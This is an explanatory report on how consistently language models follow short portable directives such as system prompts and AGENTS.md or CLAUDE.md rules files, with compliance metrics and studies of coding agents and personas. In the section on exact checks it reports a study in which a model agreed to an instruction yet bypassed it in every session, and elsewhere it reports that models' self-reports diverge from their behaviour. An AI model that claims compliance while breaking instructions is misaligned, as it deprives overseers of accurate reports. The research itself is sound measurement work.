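# Short, Portable Behavioural Directives for Language Models: What Transfers Across Sessions and What Does Not

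## What is a portable behavioural directive, and what does each instance receive?

A portable behavioural directive is a short text in ordinary language, from one sentence to about a page, that states how a language model should behave and that its author can paste unchanged into many separate runs of a model. "Answer in British English" is a directive, and so is a page of house rules for a programming assistant. A company may put the same text in front of thousands of runs a day, and a private user may carry a favourite paragraph from one chatbot to the next. Both expect every run to behave as the text states. Whether it does depends partly on the model and partly on something more mundane: which text reaches the model, when, and what stands next to it. (The long documents that some developers train into their models work differently, since they act through the model itself and need not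 be present as text.)

In this report, saying that a directive "aligns" a model means only that the model behaves as the directive's author asked. If a model keeps every email inside the company, that is evidence that the directive works in those circumstances, but it reveals little about the model's values, if it has any, because models with quite different dispositions could produce the same record.

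### What a session contains

A large language model is a program that takes a text and calculates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. It adds one token and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The calculation uses the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Ordinary use does not change them.

Each conversation with a chatbot is a separate run of the model, called an instance. Instances share the same weights but not their conversations, so two chat windows open side by side hold two instances. A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, from an empty history to its end. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output: the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, any documents and tool results, and usually some text the user never sees. This hidden text normally includes a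 system prompt, which the product's operator places before the conversation. When no directive covers a matter, the model follows its default, which is what it does without being instructed.

The software that puts all this text together is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything except the model, including the loop that alternates between the model's output and actions, the tools, the permissions and the management of context. The smallest system examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, needs roughly 100 lines of code. A directive stored on a disk has no effect on a model until a harness copies it into the context.

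### One directive in three sessions

Suppose a wholesale firm adopts the directive "never send email outside the company", and three sessions start on the same morning. One helps a sales clerk who asks questions in a chat window. Another works alone through a list of unpaid invoices. The third is a coding agent that repairs a script in the firm's repository. All three use the same model and can send email.

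The three sessions therefore share the same weights, which the directive does not alter, and each session gets its own copy of the sentence. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, its coding agent Codex rebuilds its instructions once per run. Codex looks for a global file in the user's home directory, then checks each folder from the project root down to the current one, taking at most one instruction file from each. It joins the files with blank lines and stops adding them when the total reaches 32 KiB, unless the user has changed that limit. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Claude Code. Every session begins with a fresh context, and the harness loads the project's instruction file into it again.

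Nothing else passes between the sessions. If the programmer tells the coding agent that the firm's haulage subsidiary counts as "inside the company", that clarification exists only in the coding session. The invoice session still has only the original sentence, so the model there has to decide for itself whether the subsidiary is inside or outside. The same directive can therefore be interpreted in three different ways across three sessions.

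A memory file is the exception. Claude Code can save notes on a user's corrections, and Anthropic states that the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the notes' index, whichever comes first, at the start of every conversation in that project. The notes stay on one machine. They normally do not reach subagents, the helper instances that an agent starts for part of a job, unless the subagent begins as a copy of the parent conversation. So the remark about the subsidiary might appear in tomorrow's coding session on the same computer but not in a colleague's. Even if it does appear, the later instance has it only as text in its context, with no memory of the earlier instance.

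### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

It would be natural to expect that the same weights and the same text must at least produce the same answer. Usually they need not, because the harness or the model's server picks each token by a weighted random draw. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the usual mechanism, a softmax function with an adjustable setting called temperature. If the model gives candidate token i a score z_i, and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

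p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Take a toy case with two candidates for the recipient of a message, a colleague with score 2 and a customer with score 0. At T = 1 the colleague gets a probability of about 0.88 and the customer 0.12. At T = 0.5 the figures are about 0.98 and 0.02. Lower temperatures concentrate the draw on the favourite, and at zero the system simply takes the highest score.

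Even at temperature zero, commercial services can give different responses to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. Batch size varies with the server's load, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Hardware also matters. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) got noticeably different responses when they changed the batch size and the number and version of the graphics processors.

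*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several models and processors and found that these numerical effects hardly changed probabilities near 0 or 1, but significantly changed those between 0.2 and 0.8. The study did not test whether models follow directives, but it suggests that rounding will seldom change the response when a directive makes one continuation overwhelmingly likely, and may change it when the likeliest continuations are close in probability.

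Engineers can remove the batch effect by fixing the order of the additions, as Thinking Machines propose. The same input would then give the same output at temperature zero. This would do little for the wholesale firm, because its three sessions have different inputs that share only one sentence. The sales session also has a customer's question, and the invoice session has a list of debtors with outside addresses and a task that amounts to reminding them to pay. The coding session may never need to send an email, in which case its lack of violations would not show whether the directive works.

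The surrounding text can even contradict the directive. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules, taken from projects' instruction files, about which parts of a program may depend on which others. The code already broke 33 of these rules when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. An agent in such a project receives the rule together with examples that violate it, so its job is harder than that of an agent given the same rule in a project whose code follows it.

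### The forms directives take

Operators write system prompts. For example, a firm that runs a support chatbot writes one text, and its harness places it at the start of every customer's conversation. Users write custom instructions and save them once in a product's settings, which adds them to each new chat. Coding agents have an equivalent in a global file on the developer's own computer. OpenAI's *Customization* recommends using that file for personal preferences, such as how verbose Codex should be, and putting rules about the team and its code in repository files.

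Those repository files are rules files, most often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. They are plain text files that travel with the project, and the harness loads them when a session starts. They vary widely in length. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives one example of 21 lines and another of 329 lines in 74 sections. A file as long as the second is much more than a compact directive, though it may contain dozens of such directives among its descriptions of the project.

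A skill file, SKILL.md, holds instructions for a particular kind of task. Fan and Lan (2026) describe in *Skillware* how it loads in stages. The harness first shows the model a short catalogue entry, then adds the full instructions to the context only after something activates the skill. Their corpus contained 138,133 distinct skill files, and Barbaste and colleagues found support for the format in nine of their eleven harnesses. Staged loading saves space, but it makes a skill file unsuitable for the email directive, which should apply on every occasion and would be missing from any session in which nothing activated the skill.

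People also just type directives into the chat, where they apply to that session and no other.

None of these forms forces a model to comply. Anthropic calls its rules files "context, not enforced configuration", and the harness delivers them as a user message after the system prompt. Duke University's guide to Codex, *Introduction and Control Model*, likewise separates AGENTS.md and SKILL.md from the settings that restrict which commands an agent can run, and advises readers to use the settings for boundaries where they can. Fan and Lan distinguish the written specification from the behaviour of a given run, which also depends on the task, the model, the tools and the rest of the context, so having a good directive is not evidence that a model followed it.

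### How common rules files are

Nobody can count system prompts and custom instructions because most are private, but two large surveys have counted rules files in public repositories.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 8,370 repositories to which coding agents were already contributing and found 2,303 agent context files in 1,925 (23%) of them. The median length was about 335 words for Codex files, 485 for Claude Code and 535 for GitHub Copilot. Most covered practical matters such as testing (75.9%) and implementation details (70.8%), while only 14.8% covered security.

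That sample included only projects known to use agents, so it could not show how widespread the habit was. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined all 22,854 public repositories with recent activity and at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) that GitHub's search returned for thirteen programming languages. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their top folder. The share was 59.6% among the 89 most-starred projects, and it ranged from 13.0% for C projects to 40.8% for TypeScript projects.

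The median project in this census had 818 words of instructions across both files combined. That is longer than the medians in the earlier survey, but the populations and counting methods differ, so the gap does not by itself show that instructions have grown. Nearly all the instruction sets (98.2%) contained at least one rule and 77.8% prohibited something, so a directive like "never send email outside the company" is fairly typical. It is also typical in giving no reason, as 74.0% of the individual directives gave none. Language models did most of the classification behind these percentages, and a human reviewer agreed with them only 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a description or a rule, so the figures for content are less reliable than the counts of files.

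There is also some direct evidence of portability. Zarzycki found that 3.4% of the instruction sets contained a paragraph that appeared word for word in the files of at least two other owners, and 32 sets contained the same general guidelines for how a coding agent should behave. The count probably underestimates copying because it misses borrowed paragraphs that were reworded.

The census measured which files were in repositories, and this can differ greatly from what agents received. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no project CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic notes that even a private CLAUDE.local.md prevents it from doing so. A programmer at the wholesale firm who adds a few personal preferences to CLAUDE.local.md could unknowingly stop Claude Code from reading the email directive. In 598 of the census repositories, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md each had content of their own,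 so agents from different companies may start work on the same project with different rules.

### Fading, deletion and override

When a directive reaches the context and the agent later breaks it, any of three failures may be the cause. They can look identical from outside, since in each case a customer receives an email that should not have been sent.

Fading is a fall in compliance while the directive is still in the context. For example, the invoice agent might keep its messages internal for the first hour, then write to debtors increasingly often.

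Deletion means the directive is no longer in the model's context. The usual cause is compaction, in which the harness replaces older conversation with a shorter summary that may omit the directive. Without the directive, the model follows its default behaviour.

Override can happen immediately. The directive is in the context, but the model instead follows a default, another instruction ("send the customer a quote by noon"), or the goal of the task itself, as when an agent can collect a debt only by contacting the debtor. Anthropic warns that when Claude's instruction files plainly contradict each other, Claude may follow either one arbitrarily.

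Deletion, fading and override have different remedies, so the diagnosis matters. Restoring a missing directive fixes deletion but does not resolve a conflict between two instructions that are both present. A log of the context shows whether the directive was there. Distinguishing fading from override takes more evidence, because a single email that breaks the directive could result from either. It could also be chance, since when tokens are sampled randomly, even a directive followed 98 times in 100 will sometimes fail on an ordinary request in the first ten minutes.

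## How is consistency across instances measured?

Consistency is usually measured by the compliance rate, the proportion of applicable occasions on which the model followed the directive. Measurement requires many occasions and a rule for counting them, because a single failure, such as an email to an outside address, shows only that the directive can fail, not how often it does or whether the failures cluster in a few sessions.

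The phrase "on which the directive applied" can change the measured compliance a lot. Suppose the wholesale firm's agents produce 200 replies, 20 of them emails, and 5 emails go outside the company. Compliance is 97.5% if all replies are counted, but 75% if only emails are. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, which compared instructions in rules files with 6,541 commits (saved code changes) by coding agents. Their checking scripts tended to report compliance whenever they found no violation, so a rule about Python names would pass on a change that contained no Python. They therefore counted a commit only if it touched a relevant type of file.

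Discarding runs can also inflate the result. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested agents that recommended vendors for company purchases, and left out trials in which the agent named no vendor. These made up 0.2% to 12.7% of trials, depending on the model, so the study treats its compliance rates as upper bounds.

### Compliance with and without the directive

A high compliance rate does not show that the directive had an effect, since the model might have kept its emails internal anyway. To measure the effect, a tester has to run the same tasks on the same model without the directive and compare the compliance rates. If p₁ is the rate with the directive and p₀ the rate without it, the effect is p₁ − p₀, and the share of violations that the directive removed is (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

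*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects' rules about AI contributions, such as a duty to disclose that an AI wrote the code. Without help, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still disclosed its involvement 37% of the time, and this rose to 77% when the researchers quoted the rule to it. Quoting the rule therefore added 40 percentage points and removed about 63% of the failures. The 37% rate is close to a withheld-directive baseline, although the agents could have opened the file.

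Voria and colleagues studied only commits made while a rules file was in force, so their figures cannot separate the effect of the file from what the agents would have done anyway. (A tester can also choose directives that oppose the model's default, which pushes the baseline towards zero; a later section covers such tests.)

Small samples make the comparison unreliable. With 25 independent runs in each group, the standard error of the difference between rates of 90% and 70% is about 11 points, so chance could plausibly produce much of the 20-point gap.

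### What an average hides

Suppose the directive has a real effect and the model complies with it on 65% of relevant emails, with ten such emails in each session. If the model has a 65% chance of complying on each email, independently of the others, it will comply on all ten in only 0.65^10 of sessions, or about 1.3%. But the average would also be 65% if the model complied on all ten emails in 65% of sessions and on none in the rest.

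The variance of the outcomes separates these cases. Score each email 1 if it complies and 0 if not, let p be the probability of compliance in a particular session, and let μ be the average of p over sessions. Then

μ(1 − μ) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The left side is the total variance, here 0.2275. The first term on the right is the variance between sessions and the second is the average variance within them. The table adds an intermediate case.

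| Pattern (average compliance 65%) | Variance between sessions | Variance within sessions | Sessions with ten out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every session complies 65% of the time | 0 | 0.2275 | 1.3% |
| Half the sessions comply 90% of the time, half 40% | 0.0625 | 0.165 | 17.4% |
| 65% of sessions always comply, 35% never | 0.2275 | 0 | 65% |

The right response depends on the pattern of failures. If some sessions fail on every email, checking the first email shows whether the other nine will fail, and the firm should look for what those sessions have in common, perhaps a harness that did not load the file. If failures are independent, a good first email does not guarantee a good second one.

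The last column is an example of pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines it over k runs of the same task and notes that it equals the single-run success rate raised to the power k only if the runs are independent. Reports of pass^k should state what k counts. In the always-or-never case, ten emails all comply 65% of the time if they come from one session, but only 1.3% of the time if they come from ten different sessions.

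Researchers estimate pass^k from c successes in n runs as C(c,k) / C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), 8 successes in 10 runs give a pass^8 estimate of 1/45, or 2.2%. The paper interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which takes the estimate too literally. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each run would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time. The estimator is correct on average, but it varies widely when k is close to n. Nine successes would have given 20% and ten would have given 100%, so a tester needs many more than ten runs to measure pass^8.

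A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates it as 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k). For the same 8 successes in 10 attempts, with k = 8, this gives 100%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the best, but not for the email directive, because keeping one email internal does not undo the harm of leaking seven others.

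### What repeated runs have found

Many researchers still do not measure consistency across instances. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises related studies for often reporting only the average success rate, frequently from a single run.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. The models ranged from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Outcome consistency, one of their twelve metrics, is (2p̂ − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly.

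Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months, accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly. These results are about success at tasks and may not apply to a simple prohibition. The metric is also biased upwards when there are few runs. An agent with a 65% chance of success on every task should score 0.09, but with five runs per task it would average about 0.27.

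This kind of consistency score does not measure whether anyone wanted the behaviour, so an agent that emails outsiders every time scores a perfect 1. Entropy has the same limitation. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, used it to measure how scattered a model's answers were when they assigned it a persona. They also reported the average score for each characteristic, because low entropy does not show which characteristic the model expressed.

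*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) compared pass^3 with pass@3 on multi-stage analytical tasks. The two were equal for GPT-6 Astra in one category, so it either succeeded in all three runs of a task or failed in all three. In another category, where repeat runs would mostly have failed again, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right three times in a row, and the best did so on only 11% of tasks.

A simple alternative is to sort cases by whether agents succeed always, sometimes or never, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does with tasks. Of the 2,053 rules-file instructions that Voria and colleagues examined, agents followed 54.4% on every applicable commit, 37.3% on none, and 8.3% on only some. The average compliance rate must therefore lie between 54% and 63%, which is close to the actual rate for very few of the instructions.

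Some of this split arises because many instructions had few applicable commits. The median was three, and about a quarter had just one, which forces a score of 0% or 100%. But if agents had followed every instruction 60% of the time, independently on each commit, only about half the instructions would have scored 0% or 100% given these numbers of commits, compared with the 92% observed. So agents do seem to follow some instructions much more than others, though the lenient scripts may have inflated the "always" group. These results also do not establish that sessions split in the same way. A study of 1,650 coding sessions, described in the next section, provides more direct evidence on that.

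### Test-retest reliability

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give a person the same test twice. If the scores differ, either the person has changed or the test is noisy. Test-retest reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same things agree, and the usual statistic for it is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

To calculate it, put the scores in a table with one row for each thing measured and one column for each of k runs. Let MS_B be the mean square between rows, which reflects how much the things measured differ from one another, and MS_E the residual mean square, which reflects the variation left after allowing for row and column averages. Then the standard formulas are

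ICC(3,1) = (MS_B − MS_E) / (MS_B + (k − 1) MS_E)

ICC(3,k) = (MS_B − MS_E) / MS_B

ICC(3,1) is the reliability of a single run. ICC(3,k) is the reliability of the average of k runs, and it is higher because averaging cancels noise. If r is the single-run figure, the two formulas together imply

ICC(3,k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, gave a standard personality questionnaire to several models and agent systems, both neutrally and after describing a situation such as a divorce or a day at work. Under neutral conditions, GPT-4o-mini had a reliability of 0.67 for a single assessment and 0.91 for the aggregate, which are "moderate" and "excellent" by the guidelines they adopted. (The model is GPT-4o-mini in their table but GPT-4o in the accompanying text.)

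Averaging explains the entire difference. With r = 0.67 and k = 5, the formula gives 3.35 / 3.68 = 0.91. The main text describes five trials under neutral conditions, but an appendix describes three runs, which would give only 0.86. Five is probably the right number, because it also reproduces the neutral figures for the other four systems in the table, including the rise from 0.87 to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4. The protocol also required repeating any assessment whose aggregate reliability was 0.8 or lower, which would tend to make the models look more stable than they are.

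The relevant figure is 0.67, because a person who opens a chat gets one run, not the average of five. Even that figure measures only how stable the model's questionnaire answers are, not anything it does for a user.

ICC also depends on how much the rows differ, which limits its use as a measure of directives. If a model follows every directive about 98% of the time, the rows are nearly identical and the ICC could be close to zero, even though the sessions hardly differ in practice. A high ICC also doesn't rule out consistent errors. In *Elder-Sim*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), simulated characters for elderly care had test-retest ICCs of 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy in telling their roles apart was 83.3% with a prompt alone.

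### Exact checks

All these statistics require a way to tell whether the model complied. This is easy for the email directive, because a program can read the mail server's log and compare each recipient's address with a list of company domains. The program checks the action itself, so the model's description of what it did does not affect the result.

A model's description of its own behaviour can be badly wrong. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to open files one at a time, without scripts or helper agents. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions but, according to the tool log, bypassed the instruction every time. Nine people who saw only the text output failed to identify any of the 15 compliant sessions. The experiment is a good reason to keep tool logs, but it covered only older models and a few kinds of task, so it cannot support Shin's much broader claim that no observer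 could ever reliably detect the problem from text alone.

Exact checks cover only part of what people ask for. Voria and colleagues extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from rules files and obtained an accepted checking script for 4,123 of them (28%). "Run the linter" (a program that looks for suspicious code) is a clear instruction, but the finished files do not show whether the agent obeyed it. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a deployed agent kept to a limit of one or two sentences in 72% of its replies. Its prompt also told it not to validate users automatically and to ask gently challenging questions, but it validated them in 51.7% of turns and challenged them in 1.2%. Checking only the length of replies would therefore have overstated how well the agent followed its prompt.

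### Model judges

For directives about manner, researchers commonly ask another language model to judge the output. This works best when the question is narrow. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* used Gemini 3 Flash to extract the name of the recommended vendor from each reply. When two other models repeated the task on a random sample, at least one of them agreed with Gemini every time. Broader judgments are harder. Reusens and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which characteristics a text expressed and compared its answers with 100 manual labels. Agreement was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

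Judge models can also share a bias that comparing their ratings with one another will not reveal. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 responses from 25 models. Three judge models rated every response, and 151 people rated a subset. The judges' and humans' ratings of the models correlated at 0.51 on average. On verbosity, the judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the humans', so the judges' ratings largely reflected length. A directive to "avoid unnecessary detail" could therefore appear to fail when an answer was long for good reason.

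Even random mistakes by a judge can greatly distort pass^k. If a judge wrongly reports a violation on 5% of compliant occasions, a model that never breaks the directive will appear perfect in only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of ten-occasion sessions. Testers should therefore check a judge against human labels before using it to count perfect sessions.

### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model how it behaves. Models answer such questions consistently, which makes the method look better than it is. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to every model 30 times. The resulting scales had excellent internal reliability (at least 0.93), but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. The verbosity scale had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but the models'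 reports of their verbosity hardly predicted how many words they wrote.

Studies using other questionnaires had similar results. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' stable self-reported traits did not consistently predict their behaviour in later tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found the same across 25 models, even when the test scenarios closely matched the questionnaire statements. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), self-reports and behaviour differed by 22.7 percentage points on average, and by at least 40 points in a fifth of the comparisons.

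*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an important exception. The researchers asked 11 models about their intentions in a specific task, rather than their general personality, and then gave them the task in the same conversation. On risk-taking, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and honesty, self-reports correlated with behaviour at about 0.40, similar to the figure for humans.

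When the researchers moved the task to a separate conversation, the relationship held for some behaviours but broke down for sycophancy, probably because the model's answers in a shared conversation are part of the context and influence what it does next. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those reports. Most of this research concerns general tendencies rather than compliance with a particular directive, but it suggests that asking the invoice agent whether it will keep its emails internal is a poor test. The question may change the agent's behaviour in the same session, and the answer may not predict its behaviour in a different one.

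## Do separate sessions given the same directive behave alike?

Sessions given the same directive usually shift in the same direction, but some follow it more consistently than others, and few follow it every time. Some of the most direct evidence comes from *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), which tested a very simple rule by counting how often the agent added a particular comment to its code across 1,650 Claude Code sessions.

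### One rule in many coding sessions

The rule, a line in the project's CLAUDE.md file, required the agent to start the body of every new or modified function (a named block of code) with the comment "// @tracked". The stated reason was an internal audit system. A program can detect the comment exactly, so the study needed no judge. Agents never write the comment by default, and the instruction is too simple to misunderstand.

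Each session was independent. A script reset the code to the same starting point, installed the rules file and gave the agent one of five programming tasks, with no further user input. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small web application template. To measure the baseline, 200 of the 1,650 sessions had no rules file.

In the reference condition, agents given a single 250-line file with the rule at the top marked 67.7% of 529 functions. Agents without a file marked none of 524, and the three other groups of baseline sessions also marked none, so the directive was responsible for all of the compliance. However, agents with the same model and the same file still left about a third of the functions unmarked.

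Much of the variation came from the task. Across all the Sonnet sessions that had a file on this template, compliance was 84.4% for building a button, 82.6% for adding a simple status check, 72.7% for a login system, 71.3% for an analytics dashboard and 45.1% for reworking an existing sidebar. The sidebar and dashboard sessions produced similar numbers of functions (17.5 and 15.0 on average), so the amount of code can't explain the 26-point gap between them. The sidebar was the only task that mainly changed existing code, but McMillan doesn't attribute the gap to this, because the two tasks differ in many other ways and there was only one of each.

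The sessions did not divide neatly into those that always complied and those that never did. Of the 1,150 Sonnet sessions just described, 756 left out the comment at least once. The button and status-check tasks produced about one function each and had 82 omissions between them, so at least 674 of the 756 sessions were on the three larger tasks. That is about 98% of the 690 sessions on those tasks.

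Agents usually did not abandon the rule after breaking it. They marked 55.0% of the functions that followed a first omission. Half of the first omissions came at the fourth function or later, so checking only the first function would often have missed them. An agent's explicit acknowledgement of the rule was not a reliable sign of compliance either, since agents left 28% of the functions unmarked in the 112 sessions where they gave one.

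### Changes to the rules file

The experiment used a factorial design, varying several features of the file in planned combinations. Each combination had 50 sessions, ten on each task.

| Feature of the file | Versions tested | Compliance | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | 0.096 |
| Position of the rule | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | None |
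| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two folder-level files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | None |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% | 0.053 |

None of the four features or the three pairings tested had a statistically detectable effect. This could mean that they make no difference or that there were too few data to detect one. A Bayes factor helps to distinguish between these possibilities by comparing how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. For length, the Bayes factor was 0.096, so the data are about ten times as likely if length has no effect as if it has one. For the contradicting rule, it was 0.053, so the data are about nineteen times as likely if the rule has no effect.

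The data therefore provide positive evidence for these two null results. Bayes factors depend on the effect size expected beforehand, but the data favoured no effect by at least 4.5 to 1 under every assumption McMillan tried. McMillan tested length for a steady trend from short files to long ones, so that result is weaker evidence against the idea that some middle length works best.

The null result for contradiction is the more surprising one, because Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. The AGENTS.md file prohibited comments inside function bodies unless they were documentation, and the script ensured that Claude Code loaded it. The agents still marked as many functions as before. But the contradicting rule was a general point of style, whereas the target rule specified the exact comment that functions "MUST" begin with. An equally specific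 contradicting rule might have had more effect.

Position and the number of files have no such support. The study's claim to rule out effects of more than about 6 percentage points for both is too strong. The largest observed differences were drops of about 6 points, from the top of the file to the bottom and from one file to four. Each had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the data are compatible with real drops of nearly 12.

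### Compliance over the course of a session

The largest effect in the study was one it was not designed to test. On average, the odds that a function carried the comment fell by 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. If the first function had a 75% chance of carrying the comment (odds of 3 to 1), a steady fall at this rate would reduce the chance to about 63% after ten more functions and 56% after fifteen.

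The actual decline was uneven. Much of it came within the first three or four functions, and its size varied widely by task. The odds fell by about 17% per function on the dashboard and 4.5% on the sidebar, while the login system showed no overall trend. Marking fell most sharply in the dashboard's component files, which hold reusable parts of a page. Agents marked 98% of the component functions that were among the first three they wrote, 66% of those written fourth to fifteenth, and 14% of those written sixteenth to twenty-third.

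The rate stayed high throughout for functions in page and layout files. The pooled figures recover slightly at the end of long sessions, but only because agents wrote more of these files then.

McMillan noticed the decline while examining the data and says that it needs independent replication. Later functions differ in kind from earlier ones, and the design does not separate the effect of a function's position from that of its content. The decline may not be specific to one setup, since it went in the same direction with another model, Claude Opus 4.6, and on a second, larger codebase. But the tasks were the same and every session started from a single request, so a programmer who keeps talking to the agent for hours may see a different pattern.

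The level of compliance carried over less well than the decline. Sonnet marked 56.7% of functions in the larger codebase, 11 percentage points less than in the template. Opus 4.6 marked 54.9% in the template, almost 13 points less than Sonnet with the same file and version of Claude Code.

Opus 4.7 marked 82.0%, but this figure is hard to interpret. The model needed a newer version of Claude Code, which switched on adaptive thinking (a setting that lets the model decide how much to reason before it acts) by default. The new model, the newer version of Claude Code or adaptive thinking could have raised compliance. Opus 4.7 also asked a question instead of writing code in 38 of its 150 sessions, 36 of them on the login and sidebar tasks. Sonnet complied least on the sidebar task, so losing those sessions may have raised Opus 4.7's average.

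### Personas in repeated conversations

Research on personas gives a much more favourable impression. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) gave models short descriptions of a person to play, most no longer than a paragraph. They described adults with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, such as losing focus, feeling restless and interrupting people. Each description came in three versions: ordinary prose, a paraphrase that reordered the points, and a set of ratings out of seven. In a fourth condition, the models had no persona.

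The researchers ran every combination 50 times on each of seven models, starting a new conversation each time, and obtained 3,473 usable ones. In each, the model described a typical workday and filled in a 12-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three models that had not seen the persona then rated the description on an observer version of the questionnaire. On a sample of 20 descriptions, their average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists. The intraclass correlation was 0.95, but the plausible range was 0.57 to 0.99 because the sample was so small.

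The raters' scores averaged 0.35 for the low persona, 15.6 for the moderate one and 20.0 for the high one. The persona explained 89.5% of the variance in these scores and 92.3% of the variance in the models' own questionnaire answers. Differences between repeated conversations under identical conditions accounted for only 7.2% and 6.8%, respectively, and the choice of model and the version of the text accounted for the rest.

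The models' own answers are the less useful of the two measures, because a model with the persona in its context can answer the questionnaire by repeating the description. Without a persona, their answers were also far from the raters' scores. The models gave themselves an average of 14.7, while the raters gave their descriptions 2.2.

Even for the raters' scores, the 90% figure depends on which personas the researchers chose. The low and high personas are near opposites, so almost any variation between repeated conversations looks small by comparison. If the study had compared only the moderate and high personas, its reported averages and standard deviations imply that persona would have explained about 31% of the variance in the raters' scores for the same conversations. Repeated conversations typically differed by 2 or 3 points on the 36-point scale, which is small enough for a recognisably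 distractible character but rather large for telling "moderate" from "high".

A second experiment followed 1,370 conversations for 18 turns, with another model instructed to ask simple, neutral questions. The models' own scores hardly moved, but the raters' average for the high persona fell by a fifth, from 17.5 after six turns to 14.0 after eighteen, and their average for the moderate persona fell from 13.2 to 10.8. The fall for the high persona ranged from 1.3 points with Gemini 3 Pro to 5.5 with GPT-5.1. Time explained just 1.3% of the variance in the raters' scores, so a small share of variance can easily hide a change of this size.

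Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the models may have seemed to drift out of character because the conversation moved on to topics that gave the persona less chance to show. Each rating also covered the whole conversation up to that point, and the raters might have judged long transcripts differently from short ones. They agreed with one another less as the conversations went on.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, also measured run-to-run variation, but with more detailed and less extreme personas. They listed 31 attributes of a real European Social Survey respondent in each prompt, including country, age and values. They asked GPT-5-mini to answer 15 attitude questions as each of 1,000 respondents, and repeated this three times. They asked each question in a separate call with no earlier conversation.

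The variance between repeats was 12% of the variance among real people that the same attributes don't explain. That is roughly a tenth of the total variance in human answers, or about a sixth of the variance in GPT-5-mini's own answers. That sixth is more than twice the 7% in *Stable Personas*, as expected when the personas are ordinary survey respondents and therefore more alike. GPT-5-mini's answers were repeatable but not especially accurate, with a correlation of only 0.26 with those of the actual person described in the prompt.

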